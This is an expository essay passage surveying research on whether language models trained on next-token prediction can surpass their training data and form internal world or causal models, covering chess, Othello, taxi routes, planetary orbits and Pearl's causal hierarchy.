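In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict records of Lichess games one character at a time. They didn't give the networks the rules of chess or a picture of the board. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels.

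The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a program chooses from the predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Close to 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around a 1500 level. At high temperatures, they didn't play better than the players they were trained on.

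The improvement comes from averaging out errors. Suppose that in some position each player finds the right move 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor gives the right move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. A program that draws its moves from these probabilities makes mistakes as often as the players do, while one that always takes the most likely move is right every time, because it is in effect taking a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that the first program can never outperform the best player in the data if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. Its expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the highest.

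Voting works only if the players make different mistakes. If 60 per cent of them fall into the same trap, the most likely move is the one that falls into it. This may be why the third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in its training data varied less than those in the other two sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way.

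These results are consistent with the domain-limited thesis. During training, the loss was lower when the networks matched their players, mistakes included, and a predictor that put all its probability on the most likely move would have a very high loss. The extra strength came from using accurate predictions differently after training. But the results do refute the argument that a network trained to predict people can at most match them. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

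In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model could surpass the writers it learns from. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained language models on the text. When each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and got the rest wrong at random, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature, through the same voting effect described earlier.

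A model can also gain if experts write mostly about what they know. Text about contract law comes more often from lawyers than from cryptographers, so predicting typical text about a subject already favours the people who understand it. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model which matches their text can outperform both only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0.

Here r is how well an expert answers a given question, g is the chance that text on that question came from that expert, and E is the average over questions. Experts who are better on a subject must generally write more about it. In the experiments, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects.

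The hardest questions required two facts known by different experts, so no single expert could answer them. For example, a question might ask for the language of the country where somebody was born, when one expert knew the birthplace and another knew the language. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. When it could write down the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. So a model can sometimes combine what different experts knew, but in these experiments it did so much less reliably than it repeated what one expert knew.

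### Predicting people without human limits

The most ambitious attempt to predict human decisions is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a language model from Meta's Llama family, trained further on the results of psychology experiments. According to *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, the data covered more than 10 million decisions in 160 experiments, all described in ordinary language. Even *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, acknowledges that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

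Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested how Centaur behaves when it makes all the choices itself. In one task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options. The first pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds swap without warning after 50 rounds. People usually notice and switch within several rounds. The researchers used choices generated by a standard mathematical model of learning instead of choices from real participants. Given the choices so far, Centaur predicted the next one better than the original Llama model did. When it made the choices itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end.

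A much simpler predictor, which always guesses that a participant will repeat their last choice, shows how this can happen. It makes only one error from the switch when a participant switches once, but if it made the choices itself, it would never switch. The participant's earlier choices already provide most of the information a predictor would gain from being able to adapt, so that ability would reduce the loss only slightly.

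A predictor with the right probabilities after every possible history would also behave like the participants when it made the choices itself. Centaur didn't, so its probabilities must be wrong for some histories, especially unusual ones that its own choices lead to. Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap using data from real people on a card-sorting test that wasn't part of Centaur's training. A model built for that test did better than Centaur both at predicting people and at behaving like them.

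Other critics point to human limits that Centaur lacks. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could respond in a millisecond when told to. The domain-limited thesis would explain this if few of the experiments in the data pushed people's memory or speed to the limit, because the data would then contain little evidence of those limits. Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that the basic problem is Centaur's understanding of instructions.

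Some objections would apply to Centaur even if its predictions were perfect. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism by which people reach their choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same behaviour by different processes. These are good objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they are not evidence that it predicts badly.

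### People as next-token predictors

In two experiments, people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models such as GPT-3 Ada. One might not expect this if predicting text required all the abilities that go into writing it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the experiments in 2022 in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*. In the first, people read the beginning of a web text and guessed the next token. In the second, they judged which of two tokens was the real continuation and how sure they were, which allowed the researchers to estimate a human perplexity.

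One commenter objected that the people and the models were not doing the same task. The models received tokens directly and had trained on almost nothing else, while the people had to read a screen and click on answers in an unfamiliar game after very little practice. The commenter thought the brain's language areas might predict words much better than people did in the game, but that only direct brain recordings could show this. Another replied that a calculator is still better than people at arithmetic, even though it receives the numbers directly and doesn't have to listen to them.

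The objection succeeds against conclusions about the brain's hidden ability to predict, but the models still had the lower loss on the text. Models have improved so much since that the comparison is mainly of historical interest, though it still bears on the domain-limited thesis. The small models of 2022 were far worse than people at reasoning, mathematics and writing anything long. They could still have a lower average loss than people because most tokens depend on grammar, spelling, style and common knowledge, and few depend on the abilities the models lacked.

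### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, gives the best-known argument that a text predictor must fail outside its domain. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

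Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen many similar exchanges. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus can reply that it was a great idea, but it can't work out what would happen to somebody who followed the instructions. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system which learns only from the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the connection between words and the things outside language that people use them to convey.

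The octopus fails the bear question because the messages it saw covered a very narrow domain, so its failure doesn't show a limit of text predictors in general. B could help with the bear because of things B learned before the shipwreck, which hardly ever showed in the messages. If the cable had carried most of what people have put online, it would have included advice from park rangers, instructions for making spears, physics textbooks, and reports of failed catapults. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its answers were useless. Current chatbots answer it sensibly. They have had other training besides text prediction, but the text plainly contains the facts they need.

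Even such a wide domain has gaps. People rarely write down what everybody knows, or skills they can't put into words, such as how hard to grip an egg. Other subjects appear so seldom that mastering them would barely lower the average loss. The catapult is a harder case than the bear because A has only just invented it. An answer has to combine facts about rope, wood and coconuts that different people wrote down for other purposes. Abreu and colleagues' models did worst at combining facts in this way. Networks that predict street routes or planetary orbits accurately have also failed when researchers changed the task slightly.

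The claim about meaning is separate. The octopus would never have seen a coconut, however much text the cable carried, and knowing how coconuts look would reduce its loss only as far as people describe them. Whether an octopus that answered every question correctly would still lack meaning depends on how one defines the word, so no prediction score could settle the question.

### What counts as the domain

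The domain-limited thesis is easy to protect from any evidence, because a defender can count bears as part of a model's domain if it can handle the bear and exclude them if it can't. To test the thesis, researchers have to fix the domain before they see the results.

The domain can't be just the texts the model trained on, because then every new text would be outside it. Nor can it be every text that somebody might write, because then almost nothing would be outside it. It has to reflect how often each kind of text occurs, because training hardly rewards knowledge that helps only once in a billion tokens, just as it hardly rewarded counting past three in the source with states A and B. The domain therefore has to be a probability distribution that specifies which texts occur, how often, and in what order their parts appear, together with a statement of which tokens count towards the score.

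Researchers could test the thesis with the surgeon's notes. They would train one network on notes whose headings reveal whether the surgeon changed to open surgery, and an identical network on the same notes with that detail removed from the headings. Both networks would then predict the decision from new descriptions without headings. The thesis implies that the second network should do better, by an amount that depends on how much judgement helped it predict its training text. If the first did equally well, either the thesis would be wrong about this ability or the network would have acquired it as a by-product of learning something else. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to list beforehand the other tokens in the notes that the same judgement would help predict, remove them too, and train the first network again.

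## Does accurate prediction force a model to represent the world?

A network trained on the surgeon's notes might predict her decisions by tracking the patient's condition, or by adding up hundreds of small cues in her wording. Its predictions alone can't always show which method it uses. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that a network of moderate size which minimises next-token loss also produces realistic longer passages. No test of limited complexity that examines a fixed number of tokens in a row can distinguish the network's continuation of a document from the real one. The theorem covers only the text the network produces, so it doesn't show which method the network uses either.

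The phrase "world model" adds to the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Evidence that a network represents the present state also doesn't show that it has a general rule for how that state changes.

### Reading a network's activity and changing it

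Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer adds numbers to each token's list, computed from that list and the lists for earlier tokens. After the final layer, the last token's list determines the probabilities for the next token. These lists are the network's activity.

To train a probe like the ones that read chess concepts from Maia-2, researchers record the network's activity on many texts and fit a small classifier to predict some fact from that activity. They then test the classifier on new texts. If the probe is accurate, the activity contains information about the fact. But a powerful probe may compute the fact from traces of the text that any network would retain, so researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters for comparison. Even if the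 activity contains the information, the network may not use it.

Researchers address this last problem by editing the activity so that the probe reads a different fact, then letting the remaining layers run. Almost any crude change would alter the predictions somehow, so they check whether the predictions change in the way the new fact implies. Because the edit is an intervention, like pushing the barometer's needle, a matching change in the predictions shows that the activity the probe was reading helps cause them.

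### A board the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and each disc may have changed colour many times.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. It received only the names of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained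 another copy on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read from the activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong more than 25 per cent of the time, so the probe couldn't have been working out the board on its own.

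For the editing test, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc changed. They then counted the errors in the network's predictions, which were legal moves on the altered board that it missed and illegal moves that it included. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of positions, which no legal game and therefore no training game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network computed its predictions from an internal board.

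Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler form of the same board. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when they classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, compared with about 75 per cent for black or white. This makes sense, because with these labels the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. They could flip a disc by adding one list of numbers to the activity at each layer, which left an average of only 0.10 errors.

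They also found that the internal board didn't explain everything the network did. In the second half of a game, the network often found the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it completed the board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal by then, so simpler cues can be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions correctly in these positions, which suggests that the network had more than one way of finding the legal moves.

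### Representing an uncertain state

The moves in an Othello game determine the board completely, but most text leaves its readers uncertain about what is going on. A good predictor of such text needs the equivalent of a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state the source could be in. If the source has three hidden states, the three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state.

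In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the output of a source with three hidden states. The best predictor's beliefs about this source form a fractal inside the triangle. The network's activity after each token was a list of 64 numbers, and the researchers looked for a flat, two-dimensional slice of this 64-dimensional space that matched the correct beliefs. The slice they found showed the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the slice to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong text, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

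A second source printed two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 otherwise. After seeing the first bit, a predictor that knows where it is in this cycle gives the second bit even chances of being 0 or 1. But the first bit affects the third, so the predictor's belief after a 0 differs from its belief after a 1, even though both give the same next-token prediction. A network that represented only what it needed to predict the next token could have the same activity in both cases. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of pairs of beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

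These results came only from reading the activity. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) also edited the activity, using networks of only 4,051 parameters. Their texts consisted of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol showed whether a hidden cause was plus or minus, and the other two showed effects that each matched the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, seeing one plus effect makes the odds of a plus cause 4 to 1, and seeing a second makes them 16 to 1. A plus and a minus cancel out.

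The researchers used three alphabets, each with its own probability. For one alphabet, they never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. The network still predicted it far better than a random baseline, though with about ten times its usual error, so it had carried over a method of combining evidence from the other alphabets. When the researchers edited the part of the network's activity that tracked the evidence, its predictions changed in line with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

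### A street map that could not exist

In Othello and the belief experiments, the training data came from simple artificial sources and covered almost everything that could happen. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a messier world, the streets of Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a start, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under randomly varied street lengths, and a third from random walks.

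All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Their next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activity more than 90 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases for start and end points that were not in its training data.

The researchers then used two tests that require a consistent map. If two cars reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be open to both. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same routes for both cars. If the cars are at different corners, some onward routes are open to only one of them, and the distinction test checks whether the network can find these routes. The true map scores 1 on both tests.

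| Training routes | Compression test | Distinction test (share of differences found) | Valid routes with no detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

To test detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue. When they did this at just 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Training texts averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly two thirds of routes that long would contain no detour. A single detour was therefore often enough to make the network produce an invalid route.

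Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be drawn without one. Even the map for the network trained on random routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and roads that would have to pass above others. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

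So a network can have a badly inconsistent map and still handle most detours. The network trained on random routes produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time even when half its turns were replaced, presumably because its training had included many unusual positions. Similarly, in the same tests on Othello, the network trained on random games passed, while one trained on tournament games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. Strong players avoid most legal positions, so their games contain less information about the rules.

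### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall and causes tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts tokens, as language models do, would resemble Kepler or Newton. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the planets' positions as tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

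The researchers tested the network by adapting it to new tasks with little data. A network that already represented Newton's mechanics should need few examples to learn to predict the force on a planet. They trained it further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fitted its predictions.

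Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where the m's are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The strange formulas are better read as signs that the network's answers were inconsistent than as laws it had learned.

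The data may explain part of the failure. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a star, so the orbits reveal very little about it. Training on orbits therefore did little to make the network infer the masses. But distance from the sun is plain in the data, so this doesn't explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

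*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced another part of the failure to how the earlier study represented positions. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network started with no information about which bins were close together in space, and even after training it had only a rough internal map. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors.

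The network then predicted orbits well, but what it contained depended on how many earlier positions it could see. Their simulations had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, which removed the problem of unknown masses. These are the R² values for probes of the two networks they compared:

| Positions the network could see | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
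| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given 100 past positions of a planet can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. Two positions don't show the shape of the orbit, so a network given only two has to compute how the planet is accelerating. The ellipse network predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. In this case, lower prediction error favoured Kepler's account over Newton's.

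Both networks contained an accurate description of the orbits they were trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest that a force-based network would do better in situations unlike the training data, such as when a second star arrives and the planet's path is no longer an ellipse. They read the networks' activity but didn't edit it, and the two quantities are closely related, so each network may have used some of both.

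### How good predictors can differ inside

Perfect prediction does force a model to match the world's rules, at least in behaviour. In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues proved that a network that identifies exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence accepts exactly the sequences that the true system allows. But a network that is nearly always right may still differ greatly from the true system. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven makes a legal choice in more than 99 per cent of states, even though it keeps no record of the board, because a column is rarely full until near the end.

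Counting discs would improve this program's predictions only at the few moments when a column is full. Similarly, a false street in a taxi network's map doesn't affect its predictions on routes that avoid that street, and a network that hasn't learned about force can still predict orbits accurately as long as they are all ellipses. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases like these, where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The models make different predictions on detours and new tasks, which the training loss hardly measured.

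In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues returned to Othello and trained their networks further to report the whole board. The reported boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true boards. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. This is compatible with the success of the earlier edits, because in those experiments a board was changed and only the network's next-move predictions were checked, which is an easier test than reporting the whole board.

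A network can also compute an accurate Othello board without a compact version of the rules, such as the single rule about trapped discs that a person would learn and apply everywhere. Vafa and colleagues report that other researchers who analysed networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic found "bags of heuristics", large collections of rules that each apply in narrow circumstances. In Othello, one such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, then a particular disc has changed colour. Together, many such rules can produce the right board in almost every game.

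The design of a transformer encourages this. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person can. It has to combine evidence from all the moves in a few steps. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports the same adjustment in a network that tracked a source with three hidden states. Ideal updating takes the tokens in order, and each token's effect depends on the belief so far. The network instead began by adding up a separate correction for every earlier token, with smaller corrections for tokens further back. A later step turned the total into something close to the ideal belief.

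Networks also tend to learn some kinds of representation for reasons the loss doesn't explain. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes running at once. A belief about one process takes two numbers. A full belief about every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242, but if the processes are independent, a predictor can track them separately with only ten. The network's activity settled into about ten dimensions, although it had room for many more. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, separate tracking made the predictions worse. The networks still began by tracking the processes separately, and only later used more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

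This preference helps when the world consists of nearly separate parts and hurts when the connections between the parts matter. Which internal model a network acquires therefore depends on its data and design as well as its loss. The positive and negative experiments are compatible. The positive ones found that training on prediction can produce an internal state that the network uses, and the negative ones found that an excellent score doesn't guarantee that this state is complete or consistent.

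### Large language models

Researchers can check a small network's beliefs because they built the source that generates its data and know that source's hidden states. Nobody has a list of the true hidden states behind ordinary text. Levinson (2026, *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*) tried to find belief states without such a list in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters.

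Levinson used a tool that breaks the model's activity into thousands of features, and looked for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Beliefs about three or more alternatives would form such a shape, but so might unrelated features that happen to cover neighbouring cases. If a group represents a belief, a point's position inside the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test for points near the corners, points in the interior or both, while none of three randomly assembled groups passed.

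Editing gave weaker support. Levinson pushed the activity towards one corner, let Gemma continue the text, and had another model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The only group to do well on both tests seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. It scored 0.42 for editing, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are much weaker than the evidence for Othello.

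Large models contain more structure than counts of which words follow which. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count as a position along a twisted curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the available width by an operation like rotating the curve. This is an internal model of a hidden quantity, though a very narrow one.

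Consistency is harder to establish. In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on the compression test. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so we can infer little about current ones from this result. Still, it shows that correct answers to puzzles are poor evidence of a consistent internal model, and the same caution applies to the much harder problems that models solve now.

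### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is a prominent critic of the idea that predicting text will produce an adequate world model. He uses the term in a demanding sense. In a design he proposed in 2022, a world model predicts how the present state would change if the system took an action it is considering. The system could then try out plans internally before acting. He thinks the world model should learn largely from video and other sensory data, and predict abstract features of the next state instead of every detail.

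One of his arguments is that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its text. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he gave the example of an object resting on a table. If somebody pushes the table, the object moves with it. He thought no text explained this because it is too obvious, so no model trained only on text would ever learn it, however large.

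Chatbots now answer such questions easily. Most have had training besides text prediction, and the interview itself put the answer into writing, so this isn't a clean test of whether text prediction can teach unstated facts. But LeCun's argument overlooked from the start that a text can depend on a fact without stating it. Stories about waiters carrying trays and cups on the tables of moving trains make sense only if things move with what they rest on, so a model that had learned this would predict them better. Zhu adds that text is full of actions followed by their consequences. Predicting what comes after "she let go of the glass" is practice at predicting the result of an action. LeCun's argument is stronger for skills that people can't put into words.

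LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a model produces text one token at a time. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of taking the text off course permanently, only about 37 per cent of texts are still on course after 100 tokens. This calculation assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, but a model can learn to do so in training. The taxi network trained on shortest routes behaved much as LeCun would expect, but the one trained on random routes recovered from dozens of wrong turns in a single trip.

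These replies refute the claim that a text predictor can't have any world model, as Othello-GPT had already done for a small world. They don't establish that large models have a world model in LeCun's sense, meaning one that a system could rely on to compare actions it has never seen anyone take. The taxi and orbit studies give reasons to doubt that they do, because the networks made excellent predictions but did less well on slightly different questions.

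Even a system built to predict the results of actions can have a low loss while ignoring the actions, if the next state usually follows from the present one anyway, so measuring what it has learned requires another test. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes a system that predicts the next state from the present one and an instruction in ordinary language. The paper tests whether the system follows the instructions by reversing direction words, so that "left" becomes "right", and scoring the prediction against the original outcome. The score should get worse if the system follows the words, and will stay the same if it ignores them.

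## Can a predictor learn causes from text alone?

If a system predicts the next state well but ignores the instruction, it has learned what usually happens but not what an action would change. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on the mathematics of cause and effect, long argued that every system trained only to predict observed data has this limitation.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

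Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives medical examples of each. Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom tells us about a disease, and the answer is an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x). Doing covers questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin, and the answer is a probability under an intervention, P(y | do(x)). Imagining covers questions such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. These questions are called counterfactual, and the answer is written P(y_x | x′, y′). The note *3 layer causal hierarchy* explains this as the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

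A structural causal model can answer all three kinds of question. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its causes and random noise. To find the effect of an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value, one replaces that variable's equation with the value. To answer a counterfactual question, one works out the noise from what happened, then makes the replacement and recomputes with the same noise. Suppose Y = X + noise, X was 2 and Y was 2.1. The noise must have been 0.1, so Y would have been 0.1 if X had been 0.

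Inferring a causal model from data is harder than deriving data from a causal model. Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they match 80% of the time. X could be a fair coin toss that causes Y to usually take the same value, or Y could cause X in the same way.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both are 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that both are 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
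| Chance that they differ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 when somebody sees that X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that Y = 1 when somebody sets X to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If Y causes X, setting X by hand has no effect on Y, just as pushing a barometer's needle has no effect on the weather. But a text that lists pairs of X and Y has the same statistics whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In either case, the best predictor has a loss of 1 bit on each X and 0.72 bits on each Y. Neither more text of this kind nor a better network could reveal which is the cause.

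Similarly, an experiment can leave open what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. These results could have at least two explanations. The drug may do nothing, with half of all patients recovering anyway, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it under the first explanation, but not under the second.

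In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that this kind of ambiguity is normal. For almost every structural causal model, the probabilities for seeing don't determine all the probabilities for doing, and those for doing don't determine all those for imagining. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states that the exceptions have measure zero, which means that a model picked at random would have no chance of being one. The theorem applies when we make no further assumptions. If we could assume that X came before Y and that nothing else affected both, the pairs would be enough to work out what setting X does.

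In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argued that answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. He concluded that machine learning was limited to the level of seeing.

### Reading about experiments

The hierarchy theorem limits what a predictor can learn from data at the level of seeing, but most large collections of text contain more than such data. Suppose the text about X and Y also has lines such as "somebody set X to 1, and Y was 0". Y is 1 in 80 per cent of the lines about setting X to 1 if X causes Y, but in only half of them if Y causes X. A predictor has to get this difference right to reach the lowest loss. If Y causes X and the predictor treats a set value of X as an observed one, it gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, which adds an average of 0.32 bits to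 its loss on each of these lines.

When a text reports an intervention in the world, a predictor can treat the report like any other evidence. It only has to learn what usually follows the words "somebody set X to 1", and it can do that by prediction alone.

Text can describe interventions, their results and reasoning about what other interventions might do. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, illustrate this with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks to ten inches. She then finds a cake and reasons that she can get into the garden whether it makes her larger or smaller, because she could reach the key if she grew and creep under the door if she shrank. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make the same point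 about science, noting that the data in a paper are still experimental when someone reads the paper instead of doing the experiment.

Pearl came to accept much of this. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI was still confined to the level of seeing. Pearl answered that the restrictions no longer held because "text may contain information on levels two and three", a possibility he said he had overlooked in his earlier proof. He had also tried ChatGPT on an example from his book with Mackenzie, in which a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT gave what Pearl called an A+ answer: the prisoner would still have died, because the second rifleman would have fired.

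Pearl nevertheless thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He expected it to need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the earlier one. In *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he also said that language models can learn from the causal models embedded in what people write. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he called language models a great surprise but doubted that the technique would lead to human-level AI.

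His two main claims in 2023 are compatible, because one is about the information in the text and the other is about what a particular network had learned from it. But he based the second on the claim that ChatGPT would not carry its reasoning over to a new story. Current chatbots do this easily, so that reason no longer applies to them.

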